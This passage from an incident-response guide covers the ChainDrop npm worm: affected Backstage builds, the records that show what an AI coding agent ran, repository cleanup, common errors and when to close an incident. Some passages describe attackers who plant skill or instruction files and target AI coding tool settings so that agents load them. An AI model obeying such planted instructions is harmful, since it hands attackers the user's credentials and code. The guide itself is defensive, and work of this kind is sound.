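| Executed without secrets present | Process or network logs show the payload, but the job or account had no lasting credentials | Rebuild the machine, and check what its temporary tokens could have changed |
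| Executed with secrets present | The payload ran where it could read at least one lasting credential | Follow all eight steps |

ChainDrop's workspace hooks could run without anyone installing the package. Marinho warns that a team that looks only for people who installed it will miss those who opened an infected repository.

If the team had blocked install hooks, whether the malicious code ran depends on how the team blocked them and what happened next. In the July attack on the AsyncAPI packages, the payload ran when a package was imported (Microsoft, 2026). The Phantom Gyp attacks in June got past npm's option for ignoring install scripts, according to Zscaler. A log entry showing that npm skipped a hook therefore doesn't rule out that the code ran.

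CSA Singapore recommends a simpler approach, rebuilding any system where someone installed a malicious package. This will sometimes be unnecessary, but it is a sensible rule for teams without good logs.

### Ten affected builds at Backstage

On the day of the ChainDrop attack, StepSecurity searched about 44,000 public build runs from an eight-hour period for connections to the attacker's server. Likhith reports that 15 runs matched. Five were StepSecurity's own tests, and the other ten belonged to Backstage.

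All ten were end-to-end tests, which check that the whole program works for a new user. In one of them, the payload contacted three Ethereum services and then the attacker's server within about two seconds. StepSecurity's test of keyv 6.0.0 had produced the same connections in the same order.

The attack never changed Backstage's lock file. Backstage's tests created a new application each time and installed the latest versions of its dependencies, which the lock file didn't cover, so an investigator who searched only that file would have found nothing. The same problem affects any job that checks whether a template or a set of installation instructions still works.

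Likhith thinks keyv was the most likely source. Cycode objects that no common package accepts keyv 6, and says most people got the malware through small updates to related packages such as cacheable-request. The timing supports Likhith for at least one run, which contacted the attacker's server at 09:40, before the first infected update in the cacheable family came out at 10:09.

StepSecurity found no evidence that Backstage lost any credentials. The monitoring tool in these runs was too old to detect the worm reading the build's memory, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence that this didn't happen. The stronger evidence is that the two affected workflows used no repository secrets, and their only token was a temporary one that GitHub creates for each job and revokes when the job ends. The worm could still have used that token during the job, so a team in this position should check which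 changes the token allowed and whether later builds reuse the job's cache.

Backstage's tests had also been hit during an earlier Shai-Hulud wave, when StepSecurity found the same kind of job connecting to unfamiliar sites. The tests still installed the newest packages in August, but they ran without secrets, so the second infection did little damage. Teams can also run other tests that install fresh packages without secrets, and add a cooldown before installing new releases.

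### Records that show what an agent ran

An agent can't reliably answer whether it ran a certain command last week. A new session may have no record of the earlier one, and the malware may have started without the agent. Investigators need records from several places:

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Command history | Commands that a user typed or pasted | Commands from an agent or hook, which shells usually don't save there |
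| Agent transcript | The files and skills the agent read, the commands it requested and their output | Workspace hooks, and anything a package did in the background |
| Process log | Which program started which, when, and under which account | Malicious code inside a program that was already running |
| Network log | Where each program connected and how much it sent | The contents of encrypted data |
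| Installation and build logs | Exact package versions and some of the malware's output | Code that ran later, on import |
| GitHub and cloud audit logs | What someone did with a stolen credential | A stolen credential that nobody has used yet |

The records are most useful together. Suppose a transcript shows that an agent installed a package at 14:02. The process log may then show npm starting a script that downloads Bun and uses it to run a large file, as in StepSecurity's test of keyv. If the network log shows the Bun process connecting to the attacker's server seconds later, the code ran. The transcript also shows why the agent chose the package, so the team can decide whether to look for a malicious skill or instruction file too.

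These records should be kept on a separate system, because malware with the user's permissions can alter or delete files on the user's machine. This is especially important for build servers, since many are deleted when the job ends, along with any records stored on them. GitHub has been testing a feature that records all outgoing connections from a build.

Past attacks give a rough idea of how long to keep process, network, installation and audit logs. When Unit 42 searched GitHub on 4 August, the oldest repository matching ChainDrop's pattern was 85 days old. The malicious package indexed-btree may have been available for 96 days, and the PromptMink campaign lasted seven months. Keeping the logs for a year would cover all three.

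Teams should keep agent transcripts for just as long, but transcripts often contain source code and credentials, so teams should remove the credentials before storage and limit who can read the transcripts. They also need to check whether the agent deletes old sessions automatically and, if it does, switch that off as soon as an incident begins.

### Cleaning repositories and releases

Investigators should search the repository as plain text, without opening it in an editor or starting an agent in it. ChainDrop could add its hooks to as many as 50 branches per repository, so the search has to cover every branch and then every local copy. Investigators should also check branches that seem to belong to Dependabot, because the worm ran a workflow to steal secrets in a branch with a Dependabot-style name, although it didn't put its hooks in such branches. It then deleted the branch, but GitHub's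 audit log may still have a record of it.

The team has to search beyond ChainDrop's files and also check version tags and protection settings. SafeDep found that the Miasma toolkit targets the settings of 13 AI coding tools and prioritizes branches with open pull requests, which developers are likely to open soon. It also copies the previous author's name and moves version tags to malicious commits. In some cases it removes the rule that a person must approve a deployment, and never restores it.

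The team should list every version that its exposed accounts published after the code first ran, and compare that list with the releases it planned. It must take the publication times from the registry. The GitHub release for keyv 6.0.0 became public almost two hours after the malicious package appeared on npm, so a search based on GitHub's dates would have covered a period that started too late. The team also needs to rebuild any container image or program it built with an infected package.

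A useful warning lists the exact malicious versions, when they were available, the payload's hash and what the code does. It should also include instructions to disconnect affected machines before revoking GitHub tokens. Machine-readable records, such as OSV's entries for the August attack, let other companies' tools detect the malicious versions.

The warning should also appear outside the affected repository. The first public warning about ChainDrop was an issue in the cacheable repository. That repository and the maintainer's account later became unavailable, so people could no longer read the discussion.

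### Common errors

- Checking package names without versions. Lam (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Returns*, advises matching the exact version each project installed, because npm's default versions changed during the attack. A search for names alone would flag every project with the clean keyv 5.6.0. Matching by version number across a family of packages doesn't work either. keyv 6.0.0 was malicious, but several related packages had released a clean version 6.0.0 a few minutes earlier.

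- Cleaning only the main branch. The next developer who switches to an older branch can start the malware again and lose the new credentials.

- Rebuilding from an infected cache. Lock files, mirrors and build images can still lead to the infected version after npm's default is clean again. Microsoft recommends clearing package caches and also rebuilding the base images that other machines start from.

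- Asking the affected agent to do the cleaning. Starting a session can trigger a malicious hook before the agent reads the request. The agent may also load the attacker's skill or instruction file, and it still has access to the user's credentials. If an agent helps with the search, it should run on a clean machine with newly installed settings, read-only copies of the files and no credentials. A person should check what it finds.

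### When to close the incident

One forgotten credential can keep an attack going, as an overlooked token did at Grafana (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Aqua Security had a similar problem with credentials it had missed. The team should therefore list every credential the affected accounts could read, not only those known to have been misused.

The incident can be closed when someone who did not do the cleanup can confirm each of these points from the records:

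1. The team has rebuilt every machine where the code ran or may have run.
2. Every exposed credential has an owner and a time when the old version stopped working. Where possible, someone has tested the old version from a clean machine and seen it fail. For wallets, the funds are at an address created from new keys.
3. A search of all branches, tags, workflows and protection settings finds no change that the team can't explain.
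4. Every release from the affected period matches a planned one, or the team has withdrawn it and warned its users.
5. A new build from clean sources, with empty caches, doesn't contain any of the known malicious files or contact any unexpected hosts.
6. For at least a month, nobody has tried to use the old credentials, and there has been no unexplained activity in the team's accounts.

The month is a judgement based on the first Shai-Hulud worm, which spread with the help of tokens stolen three weeks earlier. Meanwhile, the team can follow Unit 42's advice and place fake credentials on workstations and in build images, with an alert if anyone uses them. If that happens, the team should return to the first step.

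Sometimes the logs are gone and nobody can tell whether the code ran. The team can still close the incident by treating the machine as compromised and completing all six checks, but it should record credential theft as possible rather than ruled out.
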